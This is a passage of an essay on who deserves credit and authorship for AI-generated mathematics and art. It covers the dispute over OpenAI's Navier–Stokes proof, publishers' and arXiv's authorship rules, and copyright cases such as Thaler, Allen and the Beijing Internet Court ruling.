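OpenAI announced its own result about twelve hours later. The company says it heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and decided to try a new internal model on all the open ones. It gave statements A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

OpenAI also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity for the Euler equations without any outside force, a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group grew to about 10,000 agents and had a proof on 5 September. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

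Staff therefore did much to direct the search. Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, a New York Times report, that Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared their role to that of a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups". Choosing which groups to support and sharing their results is real work, but it doesn't require knowing how to build a singularity. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

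Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a much stronger claim to credit than an average author in the training data. Quanta reports that both AI-assisted efforts relied heavily on their work. Europa Press' *Ciencia.-Los matemáticos, ante la resolución del problema Navier-Stokes* (2026) reports that María Victoria Otero, president of the Royal Spanish Mathematical Society, says there would be no proof without them. Besides being necessary, their work supplied a strategy that took skill to find and that hardly anyone else was pursuing.

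### What passed between the two sides

OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge before either side had published. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares the two sides' accounts. In his first message, Bubeck told Alpöge that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input" and offered him and Buckmaster all the academic accolades. Bubeck says he believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes and was surprised to learn on a call that their result was about Euler.

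The two sides then discussed having Buckmaster write up OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and says he only thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat, and Bubeck has apologised for the remark. Buckmaster declined the offers.

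The offer of all the accolades made some sense while OpenAI thought the pair had proved the same theorem first. It stopped making sense once OpenAI knew they hadn't, because they had no priority on Navier–Stokes to recognise. Writing up the proof would have earned Buckmaster credit for explaining it but not for discovering it. OpenAI had also rejected human authorship for AI-generated proofs a few weeks earlier.

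### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, he saw "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the new model on their sessions, and says he got no answer.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It initially said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI later denied more firmly that Codex prompts from the last two months had influenced the system. If this is right, the drafts from the August breakthrough did not influence it,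 but material from the year before might have.

The use of a force is weak evidence against OpenAI, because OpenAI says it told some of the agents to try the statements that allow one. The published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could also explain why the agents followed a similar strategy. The drafts may still have played a part, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone of anything. Some reports have nonetheless gone further. García Bastida (2026), in *Murcia mathematician behind one of the Millennium Prize problems*, writes that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Martínez-Zoroa said that plagiarism would be a very strong word, according to Europa Press' *Luis Martínez Zoroa, clave en la resolución de uno de los Problemas* (2026).

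More information could help settle the matter. TNW suggests finding out which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. Popular AI explains that OpenAI may train on what people enter through personal accounts unless they opt out, but does not train on data from business accounts by default. The logs could show which papers the agents opened, which is much easier to establish than what a model learned in training.

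### Losing the chance to finish

Even if OpenAI never used the drafts, it reached a Navier–Stokes result before the people who had spent years working toward one. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta, though he was very happy for Buckmaster.

Someone who would have proved a theorem next year doesn't deserve credit for proving it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve full credit for their method, and Buckmaster and Alpöge for being first with Euler under a smooth force, which OpenAI acknowledges. They lost the chance to earn more credit, but mathematicians take that risk whenever they work on a problem that others can work on too. Losing a fair race is disappointing but not unjust. It would be different if the winner had used their unpublished work without permission.

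The two Spaniards may not have lost recognition overall. Martínez-Zoroa told García Bastida that the first result in a search for his name used to be his 2012 win in a school mathematics olympiad. Now colleagues are calling for him to get a Fields Medal. But much of this attention came from Buckmaster's statement and the dispute that followed. A quieter announcement that cited their papers might have brought them very little attention.

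### What a citation can settle

García Bastida reports that OpenAI's announcement did not acknowledge the two men at first, but that the company later added a brief acknowledgement. The men welcomed it, according to ABC Color's *Matemáticos españoles celebran reconocimiento OpenAI para resolver 'problema del milenio'* (2026). In the 166-page proof, OpenAI also places its work in a line of research that includes theirs.

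A citation can show that an idea appeared earlier and who published it. This answers most of Miller's complaint, and it keeps readers from crediting an AI system with ideas that people had first. But a citation looks much the same whether the cited paper supplied a routine lemma or the whole strategy. To show how much the Navier–Stokes proof draws on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, someone has to explain which steps come from their method and which are new.

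Citations also can't deal with private drafts. If a company removed the names from such drafts before using them to train a model, it would not know whom to cite. Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, therefore asks AI companies to document how they got each result, including the training data, the prompts and their dates. One reader of his blog objects that nobody asks this of human mathematicians, who may simply have had an idea while doing a chore. But a company can keep exact records of what it gave its system and when, and those records would help settle questions of priority.

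The mathematician Peter Shor comments under Woit's post that such disputes are older than AI. He knows of someone who told a researcher at another university about a problem and a general approach to it. The researcher soon posted a similar result, and little could be done about it. But AI companies can act on a rumour much faster, and with thousands of agents. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has asked companies to publish how they obtain their results, and ideally to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Another of Woit's readers expects mathematicians to become as secretive as Wiles was about Fermat's Last Theorem. That might protect their priority, but it would keep colleagues from building on their ideas the way Buckmaster and Alpöge built on those of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

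## Authorship rules, and whether credit must come with responsibility

Even when a paper cites everyone whose ideas it uses, researchers must still decide whom to list as authors. In the winter of 2022–2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, some researchers listed it as an author of their papers. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* recounts the debate that followed. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system can be an author if it contributes substantially to the research. Thorp argued that researchers should not even use AI to prepare a manuscript. Most publishers chose to let researchers use AI but not name it as an author.

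### What publishers require

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) has this rule because AI tools can't take responsibility for a paper. COPE (2023) adds that they aren't legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The human authors are fully responsible for the paper, including any part that an AI tool produced. The American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

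Medical journals have a similar rule. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that hiding the use of AI may count as misconduct and that authors should not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. The citation rule makes sense for a chatbot's medical claims, but it would be awkward in mathematics, where Sawin's improved bound builds on a proof that a model wrote.

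The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is stricter about who can be an author. ACM (2023) requires every author to be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for everything in the paper, which excludes AI models. It also doesn't allow collective authorship, so a company can't be an author. Harris points out on Silicon Reckoner that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of its ten August results in an ACM journal.

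ACM had relaxed its disclosure rules by 9 June, when *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026) appeared. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes the new version. Authors no longer have to mention AI help with the writing, but they must describe in detail any use of AI in the research. They remain accountable for all problematic content, whatever its source, and ACM can retract the entire paper.

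The preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians usually post their papers before journal review, doesn't accept AI authors either. The Decoder reports that people who post AI output they clearly haven't checked face a one-year ban, after which their new papers must pass peer review before they can be posted. Evidence includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as "Here is a 200-word summary".

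### The humanity of authorship

The Leiden Declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, with about 60 participants from ten countries. A working group of 16 people, including Harris, spent eight months drafting it and released it on 2 June 2026. Tao endorsed it in a public lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. But according to Silicon Reckoner, no signatory by the end of July listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation.

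COPE's rule covers only who can be an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* goes further: "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". It makes the human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations as well as correct proofs. Its reason for keeping credit with humans is that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

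The unit distance proof relies on a lot of human labour, including the number theory of Golod and Shafarevich. But if credit belongs to everyone whose labour made a result possible, the person who signs the paper has no special claim to it. The declaration also describes mathematical results as attributable to "specific authors" who take credit for discovering them, and collective labour doesn't identify a specific discoverer when a model has found the proof. The declaration's supporters need a different argument to show that credit for the discovery must go to a human.

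Gowers and Hales objected to this part of the declaration. The day after OpenAI published its ten results, a reader of Harris's blog called any requirement of human authorship "rather obsolete already". Another reader, who wants journals to accept only human authors, asked whether a human could still cite the unit distance proof. Harris replied on Silicon Reckoner that it would depend on whom the journal that published the proof named as its author.

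### Must an author answer for the work?

The publishers' rules rest on a short argument:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system can't answer for anything.
3. Therefore, an AI system can't be an author.

If answering for a paper only meant explaining it, the second premise would be doubtful, since Astra could explain part of a proof to Moshkovitz. In the *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, a group of journal editors concedes that a system may be able to explain how it created an article. But they argue that it lacks moral responsibility, which only persons can have.

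Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, apply this argument to AI systems that can carry out research independently. They argue that such systems don't qualify as authors, however capable they are, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. They also reject calling these systems "scientists". They say the people who use the systems have a duty to supervise them carefully, disclose accurately what they contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

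Pennock's earlier essay, *AI and Responsible Authorship*, helps to explain why these duties belong to authorship. In Pennock's view, authorship of a scientific paper depends less on writing the text than on authorising it as a fair representation of the evidence. A model can write "we checked all the cases", but somebody has to vouch that this is true.

The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* warns that if scientists rely heavily on AI agents, it may be unclear which human is responsible when an error harms a patient. Requiring human authors means there is always someone to ask, but that does little good if that person can't follow the argument.

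The first premise is easier to attack. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems can't answer for papers but denies that the sciences require this of authors. For example, a physicist who worked on one part of the detector behind the Higgs boson paper probably couldn't defend every step of the analysis. ACM's policy requires every author to take full responsibility, but adds that ACM won't necessarily hold them all equally accountable. The policy also allows papers to list authors who have died and so can't answer for the work.

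A defender of the rule could say that a dead author accepted responsibility while alive, and that the surviving authors can answer questions about the paper. The second point also supports allowing an AI system to be an author. One of Harris's readers argues that human authors already take responsibility for everything in a paper, so they could list an AI system as a co-author and answer for its part too.

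Levy sees three options. Journals could drop responsibility as a criterion for authorship. They could keep it and exclude AI systems, but they would then have to change their current practices substantially. Or they could ask authors to take responsibility only for their own intellectual contribution, which seems to fit large collaborations best. Whether a model could meet this standard depends on whether taking responsibility for a contribution requires more than being able to explain and defend it.

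The journal editors acknowledge that their argument may seem to settle the matter "by sheer stipulation", because it reserves authorship for full members of the moral community. It is fine to reserve authorship in this way, but the rule doesn't show that an AI system has never found a solution. A chess federation can likewise admit only humans to its world championship, even though programs also win games.

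### The tank at Bhopal

The argument from authorship to credit also has to assume that only someone who can take the blame for bad work can deserve credit for good work. Harris treats credit and responsibility together and turns to the law for guidance. In 1984 a Union Carbide tank leaked poisonous gas near the Indian city of Bhopal. Courts spent decades deciding who was responsible for the deaths and injuries, and Harris notes that nobody suggested blaming the tank. Replying to a reader, he says he looks forward to prosecutors demanding a long jail sentence for Anthropic's Mythos when it hacks into a dam.

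These examples support the second premise of the publishers' argument, because it would be absurd to put a tank on trial or send a program to jail. But nobody denied that the gas came from the tank, and investigators need to know what a machine did, and why, before they can decide which people to blame. Similarly, to know what a mathematician contributed to a paper, a reader needs to know which parts a model worked out. The tank is also a poor test because, like Harris's falling blocks, it had no skill.

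Another of Harris's readers states the missing premise, that credit for a publication's good points should go to whoever will take the blame for its bad ones. The reader adds that an AI company that wants credit for its software's good effects should accept liability for the bad ones. This is an attractive rule for people and companies. It would stop a professor from taking credit for a successful paper and then blaming a student for its mistakes.

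But credit and blame don't always go to the same party. A six-year-old who plays a difficult piano piece beautifully deserves the applause, even though her parents will have to pay if she damages the piano. A newspaper editor may have to answer for a reporter's false story but doesn't deserve the credit for the reporter's scoops. So the fact that an AI system can't answer for a proof doesn't show that someone else found it.

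### Blame for bad output, little credit for good

A person who uses AI seems to deserve blame for bad output but little credit for good output. Suppose a researcher asks a model to summarise the earlier work on a problem and pastes the answer into a paper. The researcher deserves little credit if the summary is excellent, because the model wrote it, but deserves blame for including an invented reference. Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues called this the "credit–blame asymmetry" in 2023.

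William Kretschmer of the University of Texas at Austin came across an extreme case while reviewing papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. One submission's authors admitted that they had never read it (Kretschmer, 2026, *On AI Disclosures*). Language models had generated the entire paper, and the authors wanted to see whether it would get past the referees and to train their system on the referees' comments. They deserve blame for wasting the referees' time. If the paper had contained a wonderful theorem, they might have deserved some credit for building the system, but they could hardly have claimed to have found a theorem they hadn't read.

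The asymmetry looks less strange if the credit and the blame are for different tasks. The user gets little credit for the good material because they didn't write it, and gets the blame for the bad material because they didn't check it. For checking alone, a user who does it well deserves some credit and one who neglects it deserves blame. As for the writing, the model produced both the excellent summary and the invented reference, so an accurate description attributes both to the model, even though there is little point in praising it for the summary or punishing it for the reference.

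The principle that credit and blame belong together is plausible if it means that whoever does a task is the source of both the successes and the failures. But in that form it supports attributing a proof to the system that found it.

People expect authors to check their work, so they rarely praise them for it but still blame them for errors. A single invented reference, for example, can lead to a year's ban from arXiv. This gives users a reason to hide the model's part, since they risk blame for its errors either way but can also take credit for its ideas if they hide it.

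### Responsibility without credit

OpenAI did the opposite with its August results, taking responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but attributing the arguments to its system. These positions are consistent because the company chose to publish the proofs and so should answer for them, even if its staff didn't work out the arguments.

A better criticism is that OpenAI accepted too little responsibility. Its statement covers correctness, but a correct proof can still fail to credit an earlier argument, which was Miller's complaint about the sphere-packing result. The declaration's standard also covers citations, so it would have made someone at OpenAI answerable for the missing reference from the start.

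### Authorship as a convention

Harris doesn't think arguments like these can settle who is an author, because he regards authorship as a social convention. He draws on Michel Foucault's essay "What Is an Author?", which treats the author as a concept that emerged when people began to connect ideas, literature and science with individuals. Foucault thought that in mathematics the author's name had become little more than a label for theorems.

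Harris's other source is Galison's history of particle physics. In the 1960s one laboratory with an identifiable leader usually dominated a collaboration. But as early as 1967 Alan Thorndike of Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote that the experimenter was "not one person, but a composite". By the late 1990s many experiments involved institutions in several countries, and no single group could command them. Collaborations such as SLD and DØ therefore had to write their own rules about who counted as an author.

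Galison also imagined a network of computers that would keep storing and processing data while groups of physicists joined, left or moved to other tasks. It would be hard to tell who was doing the experiment, and he compared the arrangement to a hive. Harris thinks this is close to the problem that AI raises for Gowers and Hales.

This history shows that communities can have sensible reasons for choosing different rules for author lists. SLD's decision to name its engineers only on the first physics paper didn't imply that their work was irrelevant to the second. Physicists know that a long author list doesn't show who had which idea. In mathematics, where papers usually have only a few authors, readers are more likely to assume that the people named worked out the proof.

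The reader who compared authorship to a robot's falling argues that Harris begs the question by starting from Foucault. Someone who started from Plato could just as easily assume that there is a perfect idea of an author, which we only have to apply. The reader also distinguishes being an author from the legal consequences of being one. A society can deny copyright to AI-written texts, for example, without deciding that they have no author. Harris replies that he can report how others have analysed the word and still offer an analysis of his own.

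Each side is partly right. The ordinary meaning of "author" rules out some conventions. A journal that named the sponsor of every study as its author would mislead its readers. But that meaning combines finding a result, writing it up and vouching for it, because the same people usually did all three. It doesn't settle which of these matters most when a model finds the result and a person vouches for it, so mathematicians have to choose.

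Foucault's essay may not help supporters of the declaration much. Another reader of Harris's blog points out that the essay ends by imagining a culture in which texts circulate without any need for an author.

### Signing on behalf of a model

A physics paper on gluons, a type of subatomic particle, lists Kevin Weil of OpenAI as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, in an attempt to fit a new situation into the old authorship convention. *What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that the physicists discussed the problem with the model and then spent a week checking its solution. It also reports that Weil, who had been promoting ChatGPT for science, recruited them specifically to produce the first paper with an AI co-author. If so, the author list was partly a goal of the project, which makes it a less reliable record of who contributed what.

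When a lawyer signs on behalf of a client, the client has agreed to the signature and is bound by it. ChatGPT agreed to nothing and can't keep or break a commitment. Under arXiv's rules, Weil is an ordinary author who is responsible for the paper. His name satisfies the rule about responsibility, and the words "on behalf of" are supposed to credit the model, but readers can't tell from this wording what Weil contributed.

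Middleton and colleagues think a computer program can't be an author because it isn't a person trying to connect with other people. On this view, a paper is a way of communicating, and its authors are the people with something to tell their readers. By that standard, the physicists have a good claim to authorship even if they are right that the key idea came from ChatGPT.

### What mathematicians disclose

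If the author list can't show what an AI system did, a statement in the paper has to. To find out how many papers contain such a statement, Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new arXiv submission in classical analysis and in representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) gives the results for all 152.

| What the paper discloses | Papers | Share |
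|---|---|---|
| No statement about AI | 85 | 55.9% |
| No use of AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

The results were almost the same in the two fields. De Bie thinks the last figure probably underestimates how many people use AI for their mathematics. If all the statements are true, the real share could be from 35% (if none of the papers without a statement used AI this way) to 91% (if all of them did). The sample also covers only one week, soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

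De Bie then wrote individually to the authors, about 300 people, asking them to add a statement if their paper lacked one. He had received 33 replies when he published his results. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision, while some refused to name the model they used. De Bie recommends naming the models, the sections or theorems they helped with, and whether they were used for exploring, proving or reviewing. He also wants authors who used no AI to say so, because a missing statement doesn't show whether AI was used.

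Requiring disclosure statements may not be enough. SODA already had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer found it too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and few who tried to comply gave enough detail to help. He wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures. The publisher Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that statements will be required for all new submissions by the end of the year.

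### Papers that nobody understands yet

Disclosure rules assume that a human author can explain how the paper was produced and defend its contents. The mathematicians who advise AI companies on releasing results also considered what should happen when nobody can. They received more than 600 replies to a survey of the mathematical community and published their recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

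They start from the traditional norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, that person should follow the usual practice of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company that produced it has duties of its own:

- search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced the ideas, even if the model rediscovered them independently;
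- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of a normal paper, and formalise it as far as possible;
- deposit the result in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its chain of thought, the time it took and the estimated cost;
- explain how the problem was chosen and, when releasing many results at once, how many comparable problems the models failed to solve.

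Companies should also help pay for the work of understanding their results, but they shouldn't direct it. The group wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the money.

These duties don't depend on anyone being the author. A company can search the literature and publish its prompts without claiming that its staff found the proof or asking a mathematician to sign an argument they can't follow. The proof might then have no author by ACM's standards, but somebody would still be responsible for it.

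## Pictures, texts and inventions: what the law decides

Mathematicians can leave open who the author of a proof is, but a court hearing a lawsuit over a copied picture has to decide who owns the rights, or that nobody does. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) describes a dispute over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character that looks like a wooden stick and was created with seven prompts to an image generator. NPR reports that after he appeared in a hugely popular game on the platform Roblox, a French company called Mementum Lab wrote to the game's creator to ask for licensing negotiations. There is something to license only if someone owns the rights to an AI-generated picture.

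Copyright covers works such as pictures and texts, and patents cover inventions. Both usually belong first to whoever made the work or invention, so courts have had to test many of the arguments about users, developers and systems. But legal ownership is not the same as deserved credit. American law treats an employer as the author of what its employees write for their jobs, even if no manager has read it. Copyright also protects only expression, such as the wording of a proof, and not the ideas. Someone who rewrote Sawin's improved argument in their own words and signed it would take his credit without infringing his copyright. Nobody can patent a theorem as such, so the law is useful to mathematicians mainly for its reasoning.

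### The photographer and the monkey

In the 1880s a lithographic company sold copies of Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph is the product of a machine and has no human author. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Sarony had composed the scene that the camera recorded by posing Wilde, arranging the costume and draperies, planning the light and shade, and drawing out the expression he wanted.

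American lawyers have based a test of control on this case. A person is the author of part of a work only if they determined how that part looks or reads. Suggesting the general idea is not enough. The test applies to each element separately, so a portrait photographer can own the lighting and the pose but not the sitter's face.

In the opposite case, a crested macaque called Naruto took some famous pictures of himself by pressing the shutter on the photographer David Slater's camera. An animal rights group sued Slater on Naruto's behalf. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) a federal appeals court ruled that animals can't sue under the Copyright Act, which refers to an author's widow, children and heirs. It did not decide whether Slater owned the pictures. Under the control test, that would depend on what he had done beforehand. Slater says he set up the camera on a tripod and chose the settings,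 which would give him some claim. He would have none if the macaque had just run off with the camera. The case is a poor guide to machines with skill, because a monkey needs almost no skill to produce a picture with a camera.

### A machine listed as the author

In November 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. According to CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a law casebook, he said that the copyright should pass to him because he owned the machine.

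The Copyright Office refused, and a district judge and then an appeals court agreed. The appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which has provisions that make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an application must give the author's nationality. Because the ruling rests on that wording, it gives little help with the question of whether the machine did the work. The court accepted Thaler's account that it had, and still ruled against him. The machine never held a copyright, so it had none to pass to its owner.

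On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, calls this the end of the road for Thaler's efforts, "at least for now". The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

Bomboy also quotes the appeals judge, Patricia Millett, as saying that the human author may be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Either the developers or the user could therefore qualify. The court did not need to choose between them, and Thaler was both, since he had built, owned and run the machine. Late in the case he argued that he was the author, but the judges would not consider this because he had told the Copyright Office the opposite. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* therefore turns to another lawsuit, in which a user claims to be the author.

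### 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with the image generator Midjourney. His copyright application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office had seen the press coverage and asked how he had made the picture.

Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four small pictures, and he could pick one and ask for four variations on it. When he found one acceptable, he enlarged it and corrected details in Photoshop. He said only that his prompts covered the subject, tone, colours, composition and period style. He would not reveal their wording, and compared doing so to explaining a magic trick.

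The Office was willing to register what Allen had added by hand if he gave up his claim to the rest. He refused, and sued in September 2024. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, his case is that using AI is no different from using a camera.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares what Sarony decided with what a prompt determines. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher", for instance, produced twelve pictures of green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour, so the words can't have determined those features. According to Midjourney's instructions, a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, and the system randomises whatever the user leaves out. Allen doesn't claim to have specified how many people appear in his picture or where the light comes from.

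The U.S. Copyright Office had reached the same view in general terms a year earlier. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that prompts alone do not give users of the available systems enough control to make them authors of the output. It treats a prompt as an instruction that conveys an idea, which copyright does not protect. But under the report, somebody who feeds in their own drawing is the author of whatever remains visible of it, and somebody who edits or arranges generated pictures can hold copyright in the edits and the arrangement. The Office had already applied this to Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, when it let Kashtanova keep the copyright in the text and the layout but not in the individual Midjourney pictures.

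Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* reports critics' complaint that the Office promises to judge each case separately but in practice refuses anything in which AI shaped the expression. The law firm discusses Allen's lawsuit alongside a newer one by Ankit Sahni, who gave a system his own sunset photograph, van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number for how strongly to apply the style. Sahni has a stronger claim than Allen because parts of his own photograph may survive in the result, though the brushwork comes more from van Gogh and the software.

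Both sides in Allen's case have filed their arguments. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending on 28 May, and McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* put the expected ruling in the second or third quarter of the year.

### The patron and the painter

The government compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions, looks at several attempts and accepts one. The collector is not the author of the painting, so Allen isn't the author of his picture if he did no more than the collector.

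In American courts, whether a person who gives instructions counts as an author depends on how much they leave for someone else to decide. A woman who told programmers what her company's software had to do and how it should sort the data, but wrote none of the code, was not an author. Neither was a builder who gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. But a man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in specific detail could be an author without touching the press, because the printer only had to carry out his decisions.

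Even demanding patrons leave a lot to the artist. The 1485 contract for Domenico Ghirlandaio's *Adoration of the Magi* in Florence specified the price per ounce of the blue pigment, but Ghirlandaio still painted the picture.

The absence of a rival claimant doesn't give Allen control over the picture, just as it didn't make Erdős the solver of his problem. Allen could object that the patron loses only because the painter has a better claim, whereas no painter competes with him and the law doesn't accept Midjourney as a rival. But his own lawyers concede that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

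If anything, the comparison overstates Allen's control over the picture. A painter can understand a complaint about the last attempt and correct only that, while Midjourney, as it worked in 2022, gave Allen a new picture to accept or reject.

### Can choosing add up to control?

Allen's best reply is that he prompted and selected hundreds of times, and perhaps those decisions together shaped the picture as thoroughly as Sarony's decisions about drapery and light shaped his photograph.

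The U.S. Copyright Office answers that effort doesn't earn copyright. That is well settled, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the labour of compiling a telephone directory was not enough. The Office also argues, less convincingly, that 624 attempts show how little control Allen had. A photographer may take 600 pictures of a dancer to get one good one, and a novelist may write thirty drafts. A person can fail many times and still have control if they learn from each failure and apply the lesson to the next attempt.

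So it matters whether the choices accumulate. At four pictures a time, 624 prompts give about 2,500 pictures. Choosing one of them takes

$$\log_2(624 \times 4) \approx 11.3 \text{ bits},$$

enough to settle eleven yes-or-no questions about the picture. If every round had instead kept what Allen liked and offered four ways to continue, his choices would have come to 624 × 2 = 1,248 bits. The line from *Hamlet* appears quickly for the same reason when a selector keeps each correct letter as it comes.

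The government says the record contains no sign that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. This makes the lower figure seem more accurate, but the variations Allen requested preserved much of the chosen picture's style and composition, and he presumably wrote better prompts as he went along. Neither figure measures how much the wording of the prompts determined. That is hard to say because Allen keeps the prompts secret, and the secrecy weakens his case more than the number of attempts does.

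Users of newer tools can have a stronger claim to authorship. The government says in its brief that Allen's case does not concern the image models of 2025, which let people revise a picture step by step in plain English. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Kent Keirsey made by repeatedly marking one area of a generated picture and having the software redo only that area. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the generated parts. A user can therefore earn authorship by selecting and arranging generated parts, provided that each choice stays in the picture while the user makes the next one.

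Allen also argues that accidents have never ruled out copyright. He cites a 1951 decision suggesting that an engraver whose hand jerks at a clap of thunder may adopt the slip as part of the work. The Office replies that the slip would at least be the engraver's own. In its 2025 report, it makes a similar point about Jackson Pollock, who didn't control where every drop of paint landed but did choose the colours, the layers and the movements of his arm. Chance altered details of what Pollock was making, but in Midjourney's pictures it also affects the composition, the poses and the light. Sarony won his case because he had arranged those elements himself.

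### Two rules that find an owner

Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, by contrast, the legal author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. The copyright lasts 50 years.

It isn't obvious who that person is. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), a judge considered the pictures a pool video game displays during play. The player's shots decide where the balls go, but the judge held that the player contributed no artistic skill and that the person who designed the game made the necessary arrangements. By analogy, the developers of an image generator might own everything their customers make with it. But the game's designer created the table, the balls and the rules for displaying them, whereas Midjourney's developers never planned an opera scene. A user who thinks of the scene, pays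 for the subscription and sends the prompts has arranged much more of that picture.

The Act separates this ownership from credit. It gives ordinary authors a right to be named on their work, but that right doesn't cover computer-generated works. Whoever made the arrangements can therefore sell the picture and sue people who copy it, but has no statutory right to be named as its author. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government proposed abolishing the copyright protection for computer-generated works unless people could show that it did some good.

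In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court went further and found that a user was an author in the full sense. The user, surnamed Li, had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, which he posted online. A blogger surnamed Liu removed Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li had expressed personal judgement and taste by choosing the prompts, ordering them, setting the parameters and adjusting them after seeing the first results. It awarded Li 500 yuan and ordered Liu to apologise.

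The court ruled out the model because only humans can be authors. It reasoned that the model's developers had made a tool but had neither intended this picture nor decided anything about it. This is the same distinction as between Ruska's microscope and Palade's discoveries.

Li could show how changing individual prompts or settings changed the picture. This is better evidence of influence than Allen has offered, but it doesn't quite prove control. Stable Diffusion can repeat a picture exactly if the user keeps the random starting number, called the seed, and all the other settings the same, but repeating a picture doesn't show that the user chose what would be in it. Control depends on how much of the face, the pose and the light Li had decided on before the software produced them. The Beijing judges required much less of this than the US Copyright Office does.

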